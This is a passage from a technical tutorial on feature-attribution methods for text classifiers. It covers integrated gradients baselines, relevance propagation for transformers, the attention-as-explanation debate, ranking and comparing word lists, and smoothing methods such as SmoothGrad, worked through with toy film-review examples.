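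The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. If the baseline for the three words above is a mask token with the embedding (2, 2) instead of zero, "slow" gets 2, "plot" gets 0 and "fresh" gets −1, which is the opposite order. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either. The mask baseline compares each word with a mask, and in this example the mask supports the predicted class more than "fresh" does. It makes sense to report the baseline and the classifier's score on it, and to repeat the calculation with another baseline. If the top words change, readers need to know that the ranking depends on the baseline.

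Any smooth path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, but different paths divide the total differently among the words. In the film review, a path that brings in "not" completely before "bad" gives scores of −1 and 2, the same as adding the words in that order in the Shapley calculation. The straight line raises both together and gives 1 and 0. Sarpong and Commey point out that a straight line can run through regions where the training data do not constrain the slopes, and that long flat stretches can dilute the scores of important inputs.

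Discretized integrated gradients is a variant for text that uses a nonlinear path to stay close to the embeddings of real words. It picks nearby vocabulary words as intermediate points and adjusts them so that every coordinate moves steadily from the baseline to the target word. This makes the individual points more realistic, though the words may not form a plausible sentence together.

Sequential integrated gradients scores one word at a time. It moves that word from the mask token's embedding to its actual embedding while the other words stay fixed, so the sentence stays mostly intact. By the same argument that proves completeness, the sum of a word's scores over its embedding coordinates must equal the classifier's score for the full text minus its score with that word masked. This sum is the same as leave-one-out with masking, which needs one extra call per word instead of dozens. The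 sequential method therefore adds something new only if the user wants the separate coordinate scores or combines them in another way, such as with a norm.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the target score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the words. The total stays the same at every layer. The basic rule for a linear layer is

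Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, xᵢwᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to that unit, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contributed 6 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 12 and −4. When a unit applies a nonlinear function to a single number, the relevance passes through unchanged.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the leave-one-out scores in a linear network. In a network of ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero) with no constant terms, it equals gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this connection to calculate LRP for transformers in one backward pass, multiplying the input by a gradient computed with modified slopes at certain layers.

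Transformers need extra rules because their attention layers multiply weights by "value" vectors, and both depend on the text. For each token, an attention layer compares the token with all the others, uses a softmax to turn the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers also left out the layers between the attention layers.

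The current version is *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024). At a product, it gives half of the relevance to each factor. At a softmax, it uses a linear approximation around the actual input and assigns some of the relevance to a constant term. The constant is needed because a softmax over N tokens outputs 1/N for each even when all its inputs are zero. On the film formula, the product rule splits the 4 points of the negation term equally, so AttnLRP also gives 2, 1 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues report that it is more faithful than the alternatives on several large language models, including LLaMA 2, and takes roughly as much compute as one backward pass.

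A weakness of the halving rule, found in later work, is that it can give different scores for networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. A network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three inputs, while one that computes 2 × (3 × 4) assigns 12, 6 and 6. The scores therefore depend partly on how the network is written. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses the term implementation invariance for the requirement that scores depend only on the function, which integrated gradients meets. You, Zeng and colleagues also trained two small image networks that computed the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

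They then compared several explainers on BERT classifiers for movie reviews, using single sentences (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB). CP-LRP is an older version of LRP that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, combined across layers. The deletion gap compares removing the lowest-ranked tokens first with removing the highest-ranked first, and a larger gap is better.

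| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You et al. treat leave-one-out as the reference, and by that standard CP-LRP is the best approximation, at least on single sentences. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. But both forms of LRP did better than leave-one-out itself on the deletion gap, by a wide margin on the longer reviews. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore does not prove that a ranking is bad, since the method may just be measuring something else.

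Integrated gradients did poorly on both measures, so its result is harder to discount, but the method itself may not be the cause.

The set-up may be at fault instead. You et al. scaled each text's scores to sum to 1. If they did this by dividing by the total, they reversed the word ranking in every text whose scores had a negative total. The outcome also depends on the baseline, as always with this method.

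### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against using attention weights as attribution scores, although they are convenient because they already exist, are positive and sum to 1. In recurrent networks with an attention layer, the weights agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also shuffle the weights, or construct very different ones, and get almost the same prediction. If very different sets of weights lead to nearly the same output, it is hard to say that either set explains it.

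In a reply the same year, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the network alone, although a network learns its attention weights and other parameters together. They argued that a fair rival would be a complete trained model whose attention weights differ from the original model's on every text. They trained such models and found that the rival weights were less useful than the original ones when supplied to a simpler network. They also pointed out that on some datasets a model with uniform weights does just as well, so attention cannot explain much there. According to Sarpong and Commey, Wiegreffe and Pinter treat attention as one plausible explanation without claiming that it is the only one.

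The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights are not the only possible explanation of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this but argued that it doesn't make the weights meaningless. Neither result shows that ranking words by attention weight is faithful.

An attention layer multiplies each word's weight by its value, which suggests that the words with the largest weights will often not be the ones that contribute most to the score. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.9 and a value that adds 0.1 to the score per unit of weight, while "superb" has a weight of 0.1 and a value that adds 20. "The" then contributes 0.09 and "superb" contributes 2. Achtibat and colleagues add that attention weights are not specific to a class, so they give the same list for why a review is positive as for why it is not negative. The weights also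 leave out the feed-forward layers, where researchers have found that language models store much of their factual knowledge.

Attention rollout tries to account for depth by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers, usually after averaging each with the identity matrix to represent the part of a token's vector that passes through the layer unchanged. It still ignores the value vectors. In You and colleagues' experiments, its correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero, although its deletion gap was better than that of integrated gradients. Attention weights are therefore useful for seeing where a layer takes information from and as one ingredient of methods such as LRP, but the evidence does not support using them alone to rank words.

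### What complete scores cannot reveal

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have the strongest mathematical justification of the methods so far, but it does not guarantee that a user can predict the model's behaviour from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

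The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds as one input moves within a fixed distance of its current value, for example whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two possible behaviours. Let specificity be the chance of being right when the model has one behaviour, and sensitivity the chance when it has the other, each for the least favourable model. Then

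specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Two models with a single input show why. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. The first model outputs the input itself, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.2 at an input of 0.8, then falls to 1 at an input of 1. Completeness forces both attribution scores to be 1, yet near the actual input the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. The proof generalizes this by showing that, whatever a model does near the input, its behaviour further away can be adjusted to produce any score.

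The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. Embeddings are continuous, so the theorem is relevant to small changes in them. Words that are only present or absent do not fit the first assumption, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. The film review shows a similar error even with two values, since "bad" has a score of 0 under both methods but deleting it lowers the target score by 2.

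The theorem does not show that the scores divide credit wrongly. It also does not apply to linear models, where most methods recover the behaviour correctly, or to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. Because it is a worst-case result, trained networks might behave better than it implies.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. None of the datasets contained text, so it is still unclear how often the problem affects word rankings.

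Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem shows something different, since integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to their description by proving that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently.

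As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what the user wants to know and querying the model directly. This can take many model evaluations. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 evaluations to catch over 90% of the cases. For a user who wants to know what happens when one word is removed, the direct query is leave-one-out, which takes one model call per word.

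## From scores to a ranked list, and how to compare two lists

An explainer usually returns one score per token, but the reader sees a short list of words. Turning the scores into that list requires choices, often made by accepting a software library's defaults. These choices can change the top word even when the classifier, the text and the explainer stay the same.

### Merging pieces and ordering words

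When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the word's score is usually the sum, mean or maximum of the pieces' scores. Suppose an explainer gives these scores for the negative class in a hostile film review.

| Word | Scores of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unwatchable" | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "overlong" | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "dull" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

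"Unwatchable" comes first by sum, second by mean and last by maximum. The sum is the safest rule for signed scores because it preserves completeness, but it can favour words with many pieces. The mean has the opposite bias and lowers the score of a word when only one of its pieces matters. The maximum ignores negative pieces, so it ranks "overlong" second even though the word's two pieces nearly cancel out. Leave-one-out and LIME don't need a rule for combining pieces if they remove whole words.

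Unless the pieces of split words are merged, fragments end up in the list. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a BERT classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. Under Partition SHAP, the approximation that keeps neighbouring words together, its high-scoring items included "ing" and "tin".

The next choice is whether to sort by the signed score or by its absolute size. In the earlier example with dot products of 3 for "fresh", 0 for "plot" and −2 for "slow", the signed order is "fresh", "plot", "slow", while the absolute order moves "slow" up to second place. The difference can be large in practice. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde listed the ten words with the highest average scores for dementia and the ten with the lowest. "Okay" had the lowest signed average, at −0.52, but the largest average absolute score, at 0.58, so it would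 come last in a signed list of those twenty words and first in an absolute one. Signed order is better for a reader who wants the evidence for a class, and absolute order for a developer looking for anything that moves the score, as long as the list still shows the signs.

Repeated words raise a similar problem, because most gradient methods score each occurrence separately. If "the" occurs twelve times with a score of 0.1 and "superb" occurs once with a score of 1, summing the scores ranks "the" first, while taking the mean or maximum ranks "superb" first. The sum comes closer to the word's total contribution to the text, while the maximum shows the influence of its most influential occurrence.

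Many developers remove stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and punctuation to make the list easier to read. But standard stopword lists often include "not", which has the highest leave-one-out score in the film review. A filter can also hide a fault in the classifier. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's twenty words included "uh" and "xx", which came from the transcription and not the speaker. Removing "xx" would have hidden that the scores depend on how someone typed up the recording. It is better to filter only the displayed list, after scoring, and to report how much of the total score the filter removed.

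A ranking also needs a rule for ties. In the film review, leave-one-out gives "superb" and "bad" 2 points each and the other seven words 0. A top-five list has to include some of those seven, and software that breaks ties by position will start with "The" and "film", even though they have no effect on the score. Ending the list before the zeros prevents this, and showing tied words as tied keeps readers from seeing an order where there is none. The order of tied words also determines which ones a deletion test removes first.

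### Where the list stops

With a fixed k, every list has the same length, whatever the scores. If the scores are 3, 2.9 and 0.1, a top-one list leaves out a word that matters almost as much as the first, and a top-three list includes one that hardly matters. A fixed score threshold does not solve this problem, because scores tend to shrink as texts get longer.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, propose letting k depend on the scores. Their rule keeps a token if it scores higher than both of its neighbours and above the average for the text. They tested it on a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The rule kept an average of 4.5 tokens with Partition SHAP and 7.3 with integrated gradients, while people asked to highlight the important words chose about 4. It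 also brought integrated gradients and gradient times input closer to the other explainers than a short fixed list did, but it did not improve on fixed lists of more than five tokens.

The rule treats a run of high-scoring neighbours as one signal, so it can drop important words. If the film review ends with a full stop, the rule keeps "not" and "superb" but drops "bad" because its neighbour "not" scores higher, even though "bad" and "superb" have the same leave-one-out score. A reader who sees "not, superb" will probably not guess that the classifier was responding to "not bad". *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) adds that earlier methods for choosing a variable k do not explicitly account for negative scores.

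### Lists for a whole class

Averaging scores over many texts gives a list for a class instead of a single decision. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, did this for eight kinds of web text, including how-to guides, opinion and online discussion. Their classifier was XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split 38,760 texts at random into about two-thirds for training and one-third for validation, and train a new classifier on the first part.
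2. Run integrated gradients on the validation texts, scale each text's scores so that their squares sum to 1, and give each word the maximum score of its pieces.
3. Take the 20 top-scoring words from each text that the classifier labeled correctly, and average each word's scores within each class.
4. Repeat all this 100 times. Keep only the words that were selected in more than 60% of the runs and that occur in more than five texts.

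The last step removes words that ranked high only because of one data split or one training run. The list for online discussion began with "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer". On average, 82 of a class's top 100 words appeared in no other class's list. No word passed the filter for spoken texts. The classifier also performed poorly and inconsistently on that class, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 26%.

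A list like this is little help in explaining any one decision. The top word for opinion texts, "psalms", was selected in 94% of the runs, but that is not the share of opinion texts that contain it, which is presumably small. The scaling in the second step also favours words from short texts. Each word gets 0.5 in a text of four equally important words, but only 0.1 in a text of a hundred.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel out in an average. In the film classifier, "bad" has a leave-one-out score of 2 when "not" is present and −2 when it is absent. If half the texts that contain "bad" also contain "not", its average score is 0, although the word affects every one of those decisions. Reporting the average size next to the signed average, as Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did, would reveal this, because the average size is 2. In their results, the scores for "cookies" partly cancelled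 out, with a signed average of 0.11 and an average size of 0.30, so the word must have counted for dementia in some places and against it in others.

The procedure has two further limits. Rönnqvist and colleagues used only correct predictions, so their lists leave out whatever caused the mistakes, though they note that one could run the same steps on incorrect predictions. Also, because the scores come from 100 classifiers, the list describes what this kind of training tends to produce, but a single deployed classifier may rely on a word that the filter removed.

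### Measuring how alike two lists are

Spearman's correlation compares the two ranks of each word. For n words without ties, where dᵢ is the difference between word i's ranks in the two lists, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation counts pairs of words instead. If C pairs are in the same order in both lists and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

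Both measures give 1 for identical lists and −1 for reversed ones, and average 0 for unrelated ones. Lists with ties require adjusted versions of both formulas.

Top-k Jaccard overlap depends only on which words are in the top k. It divides the number of words in both top-k sets by the number in at least one. Two lists that share 8 of their top 10 words have a Jaccard overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Some papers report the simpler fraction 8/10, so figures with similar names may not be comparable. For two explainers, the agreement@k measure used by Kamp and colleagues equals (1 + Jaccard)/2, so two lists with no words in common would score 0.5.

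Rank-biased overlap compares the lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · A(d)

A(d) is the fraction of the first d words that the two lists share, and the sum runs over all depths d. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the first few words.

Swapping two neighbouring words in a list of five shows how these measures differ. The table shows rank-biased overlap divided by the highest value it can reach with five words, so identical lists score 1.

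| Measure | Ranks 1 and 2 swapped | Ranks 4 and 5 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spearman | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Top-1 Jaccard | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Each swap reverses one pair out of ten, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 in both columns. But only the first swap changes the top word. A correlation over the whole list therefore needs to be reported with a top-k measure, where k is the number of words displayed. If readers focus on the first word, top-1 agreement or rank-biased overlap is also needed, because neither swap changes top-3 Jaccard.

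Long texts make the problem worse. If two lists of 100 words have the same first five words in the same order, but the other 95 are in unrelated orders, their Kendall correlation would average only about 0.10. If the lists are identical except that the first five words are reversed, it is 0.996. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a real film-review sentence for which several explainers highlighted roughly the same words, but the average Kendall correlation was 0.01.

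People who use these lists mostly care about the top. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who said they typically look at the top 5 to 10 features. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and 18 also paid close attention to the order of those features.

### How much explainers disagree

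An earlier study, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input) and two approximations of SHAP. It used 500 texts from each of five datasets. The average Kendall correlation between methods was 0.27, excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other. It was 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. On single sentences from film reviews, the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

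One likely reason is that transformers combine words in more complicated ways. When leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients use the same baseline, they give the same scores for a classifier that simply adds up one contribution per word, and differ only when words interact.

Krishna and colleagues compared explainers' top 11 words for an LSTM that sorts news items by topic. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than 10% of the top words were in the same position in both lists. This measure is harsh, because if one explainer puts a new word at the top and leaves the rest in order, every other word moves down a place and the agreement is zero, even though the lists share ten of their eleven words. Gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words when position was ignored. Two random lists would share about 25%, because the 11 words were a quarter of an average text.

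It is hard to predict which explainers will agree. Krishna and colleagues found the highest correlations among the gradient methods, but Kamp and colleagues found the closest match between Partition SHAP and LIME, with integrated gradients and gradient times input in the lowest group.

Newer studies still find disagreement between explanation methods. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared integrated gradients with Partition SHAP on the twenty words in their two lists. Only 11 had the same sign under both methods, about what coin flips would give, and the Spearman correlation was 0.36. Part of the disagreement may come from training, because the integrated gradients scores were averages over five trained classifiers and the SHAP scores came from one. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract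 Classification*, compared the top 20 tokens of five explainers. Agreement was strong for well-defined diagnostic categories and dropped markedly for a vague general category, where the classifier also did worst.

The order can differ even when the set of top features is nearly the same. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which uses credit data, not text, SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features, but the Kendall correlation between their rankings of those eight was 0.43. LIME's first feature was eleventh in SHAP's list.

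### Why disagreement does not identify the wrong list

Two lists can differ because the methods behind them measure different things. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are both correct for the film review, yet the Kendall correlation between their scores for "not", "superb" and "bad" is 0. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is right is usually a badly posed question, because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties the user prefers.

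The settings may also differ without anyone noticing. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares rankings of the words in a prompt when only the target score changes. The rankings for a token's logit and for its log probability had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 and a top-5 overlap of 0.60. Some correlations between different explainers are higher than 0.57. Before attributing a difference to the explainers, it makes sense to check that both lists use the same target score, baseline or removal rule, and way of merging pieces.

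If two procedures are supposed to estimate the same quantity with the same settings but their scores are far apart, at least one estimate must be poor. A low rank correlation is weaker evidence of error, because tiny errors can reorder dozens of words whose scores are all close to zero.

Agreement between two lists also doesn't show that either is right. Explainers that use the same misleading baseline can make the same mistake, and related algorithms tend to agree whether or not they are right. In their 2021 paper, Neely and colleagues recommend testing an explainer's quality instead of its agreement with other explainers. In their 2022 paper, they also suggest having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, but that would favor plausible explanations, which may not be faithful.

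There is some evidence that the explainer that differs most from the others is more often at fault. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two transformers on random strings of words or punctuation marks with random labels, so that no token or position carried any information about the class. They recorded where the top-ranked token fell under six explainers. In all six combinations of dataset and classifier, the explainer whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was also furthest from an even spread, and in five of the six it was the plain gradient. For the type of token chosen, the same explainer was furthest on both measures in four of the six combinations. Part of this match is built in, because if most explainers are close to an even spread, the one furthest from it will also be furthest from them.

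## Smoothing and denoising the scores

The plain gradient may disagree with other explainers so often because a network's slope can change sharply between inputs with almost the same score, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the points around it. Smoothing is meant to fix this by averaging attribution scores over many noisy copies of the input or the model. Denoising is a broader term that also covers filters and significance tests. Both can make a ranking steadier, and some forms make it more faithful, but an average over noisy copies may describe a different function from the one that produced the decision.

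### SmoothGrad on text

Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad for images in 2017. On text, the noise goes into the embeddings, because a word itself cannot change by a small amount:

1. Fix the target score and look up the embedding of every token.
2. Add a random number to every entry of every embedding. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise size.
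3. Run the classifier on the noisy embeddings and compute the gradient of the target score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m noisy copies, and average their gradients.
5. Reduce each token's average gradient to one number, for instance by taking its dot product with the original embedding, then merge the pieces of split words and sort.

In this version, slopes with opposite signs cancel in step 4. Some implementations instead take the absolute value or norm of each copy's gradient before averaging, so they measure the average size of the slopes regardless of sign.

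The signed version has an exact interpretation. Let the blurred model be the classifier's average score over the noise:

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + ε) over random noise ε

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so signed SmoothGrad is the gradient of the noise-averaged model f_σ. Yeh and colleagues point out that if someone deploys f_σ, SmoothGrad is simply the plain gradient of the deployed model. Such models can also come with stability guarantees, which a later section covers. But most people deploy f, so SmoothGrad explains a model they do not use.

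The redundancy example shows that the blurred model can differ greatly from the real classifier. The classifier's score is min(W1 + W2, 1), and both praising words are present. With noise of size 1, the blurred model gives this text 0.80 instead of 1. Deleting one praising word lowers the blurred score to 0.44 but leaves the real classifier's score at 1.

The blurred model is sometimes a better guide to the effect of a large change in an input. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two inputs, a and b, that increases only with a in one narrow strip and only with b in the next. At (20, 11.9) its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so b seems irrelevant. At (20, 12.1) its value is 16.1 and its gradient is (0, 1). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 lifts the value to 18, or 0.5 per unit, and averaging the gradient over a very wide area also gives about 0.5 for each input. The plain gradient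 at the first point is therefore accurate if b rises by 0.05, but it misses the effect of raising b by 4. The main argument for smoothing a word ranking is that removing a word is also a large change.

### What the noise does to the toy classifiers

In the film classifier, the slope for "not" is −1 + 4B. Noise turns B into 1 + ε, so the slope becomes 3 + 4ε, which still averages 3. The slope for "bad" also still averages 2, and the slope for "superb" is 2 in every copy. Signed smoothing therefore doesn't change the slopes on average, whatever the noise size. The blurred model equals the original here because the formula is linear in each word separately.

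Averaging absolute slopes gives a different list because negative slopes count as positive. At noise 1, the slope is negative in 23% of copies for "not" and 31% for "bad", so their averages rise to about 4.05 and 3.58, while "superb" stays at 2. This puts "bad" far ahead of "superb", although the two were tied before and deleting either word lowers the score by 2. The difference comes entirely from the negation term, which makes the slope for "bad" depend on "not". Absolute averaging gives a word a higher score for interacting with other words, so a reader who takes the list as the effect of each word will misread it. At noise 0.25 the effect almost disappears, and "bad" gets 2.02.

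Smoothing does help with the redundant words. Their slope is 1 instead of 0 in copies where the noise pushes their sum below the cap. At noise 1, this happens in 24% of copies, so each word scores 0.24 and ranks above the neutral words. At noise 0.25, it happens in only 0.2% of copies, so each word scores about 0.002.

Multiplying each copy's gradient by the noisy embedding in step 5, instead of by the original one, can undo this gain. The slope is 1 only in copies where the noise has made the word embeddings small, so the products are small too, and each redundant word gets a score of 0.02 instead of 0.24.

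VarGrad scores each word by the variance of its gradients over the noisy copies, instead of their average. A word whose gradient is the same in every copy scores 0, however large that gradient is.

| Method, noise 1 | "superb" | "not" | "bad" | Each redundant word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Signed average | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Absolute average | 2 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 0.24 |
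| Variance (VarGrad) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0.18 |

VarGrad gives "superb" the same score as "film" and "the". It is useful for finding words whose effect depends on context, but it is a poor measure of how much a word contributes.

NoiseGrad adds noise to the model instead of the text. It multiplies each weight by a random number with a mean of 1, computes the scores, and averages them over many such noisy models. In the film classifier, the weights are 2, −2, −1 and 4, and the signed averages are again 2, 3 and 2. If the two redundant words have weights of 1 and the noise size is 1, each word gets 0.02, because the slope again differs from zero mainly when the weights are small. The input stays an ordinary text, which avoids embeddings that correspond to no word, but the scores now describe a family of damaged versions of the classifier. Averaging over retrained models is similar, except that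 each of those models has learned the task.

### How much noise, and how many copies

There is no natural choice for the noise size σ. Noise is added to every entry of an embedding, so the total displacement grows with the number of entries. In an embedding with 768 entries, noise with σ = 0.05 moves the vector by about 0.05 × √768 ≈ 1.4. If the entries are typically about 0.05 in size, the noise is about as long as the embedding. Reporting the noise relative to the length of the embeddings is therefore more informative than reporting σ alone.

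Too little noise hardly changes the slopes, so the result is close to the plain gradient. If there is too much, the classifier receives inputs unlike any text, and its slopes there may have little to do with its decision. A simple check is to halve and double the noise and see whether the top words stay the same.

Using more copies reduces random error. In the film classifier, the standard error of the slope for "not" is 4σ/√m, where σ is the noise level and m is the number of copies. At noise 1 with 50 copies, the standard error is 0.57, and about 11% of runs wrongly rank "bad" above "not". Reducing this to below 1% takes about 175 copies. The plain gradient gives the correct order every time from a single pass, so smoothing only adds variation here. For the redundant words at noise 0.25, informative copies are so rare that 89% of runs with 50 copies return exactly 0.

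Fifty copies also mean fifty forward and fifty backward passes, so SmoothGrad is cheaper than leave-one-out only on long texts.

### Infidelity, sensitivity and the trade between them

Two measures from Yeh and colleagues make it possible to see what smoothing gains and loses. Infidelity, described earlier in words, has this formula, where a(x) is the list of attribution scores for input x and I is a random alteration:

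infidelity = average over I of [ I · a(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

If the alterations remove whole words, I · a(x) is the sum of the removed words' scores, which the formula compares with the actual fall in the target score. Sensitivity is the largest change in the scores that a small change in the input can cause:

sensitivity = largest ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ over inputs y within distance r of x

Lower is better for infidelity. For sensitivity, lower means more stable, but a constant explanation gets a perfect 0.

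Infidelity and sensitivity are both easy to calculate for the redundancy classifier. For infidelity, the alterations are removing one praising word, removing the other, and removing both, each equally likely. The classifier's output actually falls by 0, 0 and 1, respectively. For sensitivity, each word's value can move by up to 0.6, which is enough to bring the sum below the cap. The table gives the change in one word's score, and the two words' scores always change together.

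| Noise size | Score of each word | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

More noise always lowers sensitivity, but infidelity falls until the noise reaches about 1.6 and then rises. Choosing the noise size by stability alone would lead to the last row. Smoothing can also raise infidelity from the start. When the alterations remove one scoring word at a time from the film review, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0, and averaging absolute slopes at noise 1 raises it to 1.2.

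Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern on images of handwritten digits. As they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. At a radius of 0.2, averaging over 200 copies lowered the sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

Their other image results are less favourable. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing gradient times input roughly halved its sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but barely changed its infidelity (0.25 to 0.24), so the gain was almost entirely in stability. On the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, smoothing left sensitivity at 1.15 and reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94. With integrated gradients on the same pictures, smoothing barely changed infidelity (16.03 to 15.90).

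They also give a mathematical account of when smoothing should help. If the scores change much more than the model's output between neighbouring inputs, the scores must have high infidelity at some of those inputs, so there is something for smoothing to correct. After smoothing, infidelity is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times its average over the nearby inputs. C₁ is small if the model responds to the alterations in almost the same way at all those inputs, relative to the errors in the scores. C₂ is never above 1, and it is small if the errors at different inputs have opposite signs and cancel. The bound guarantees an improvement on that average only when C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁, which requires C₁ to be below 1/4. In other words, smoothing is safe where the scores are erratic and the model is not. Where the model itself changes quickly, as it may when noise moves a word's embedding a long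 way, the theorem gives no assurance.

Lower infidelity did not necessarily make explanations more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained one model that relied on a picture and another that relied on its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from an explanation whether a model was using the picture or the caption. Smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised people's accuracy only from 47% to 50%, one more correct answer out of 32 and no better than guessing. Their accuracy was 88% with scores chosen to minimise infidelity for removing the picture or the caption.

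### Testing whether a score is more than noise

Averaging hides how much the scores varied. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, propose a method called MeTFA that uses this variation to test each score. It works with any explainer:

1. Make N noisy copies of the text. Gan and colleagues replace each word with a synonym with a probability of 0.5.
2. Run the explainer on every copy, which gives each word N scores.
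3. Choose a threshold that separates important from unimportant words. Their default is to sort all the scores into two clusters and use the break between them.
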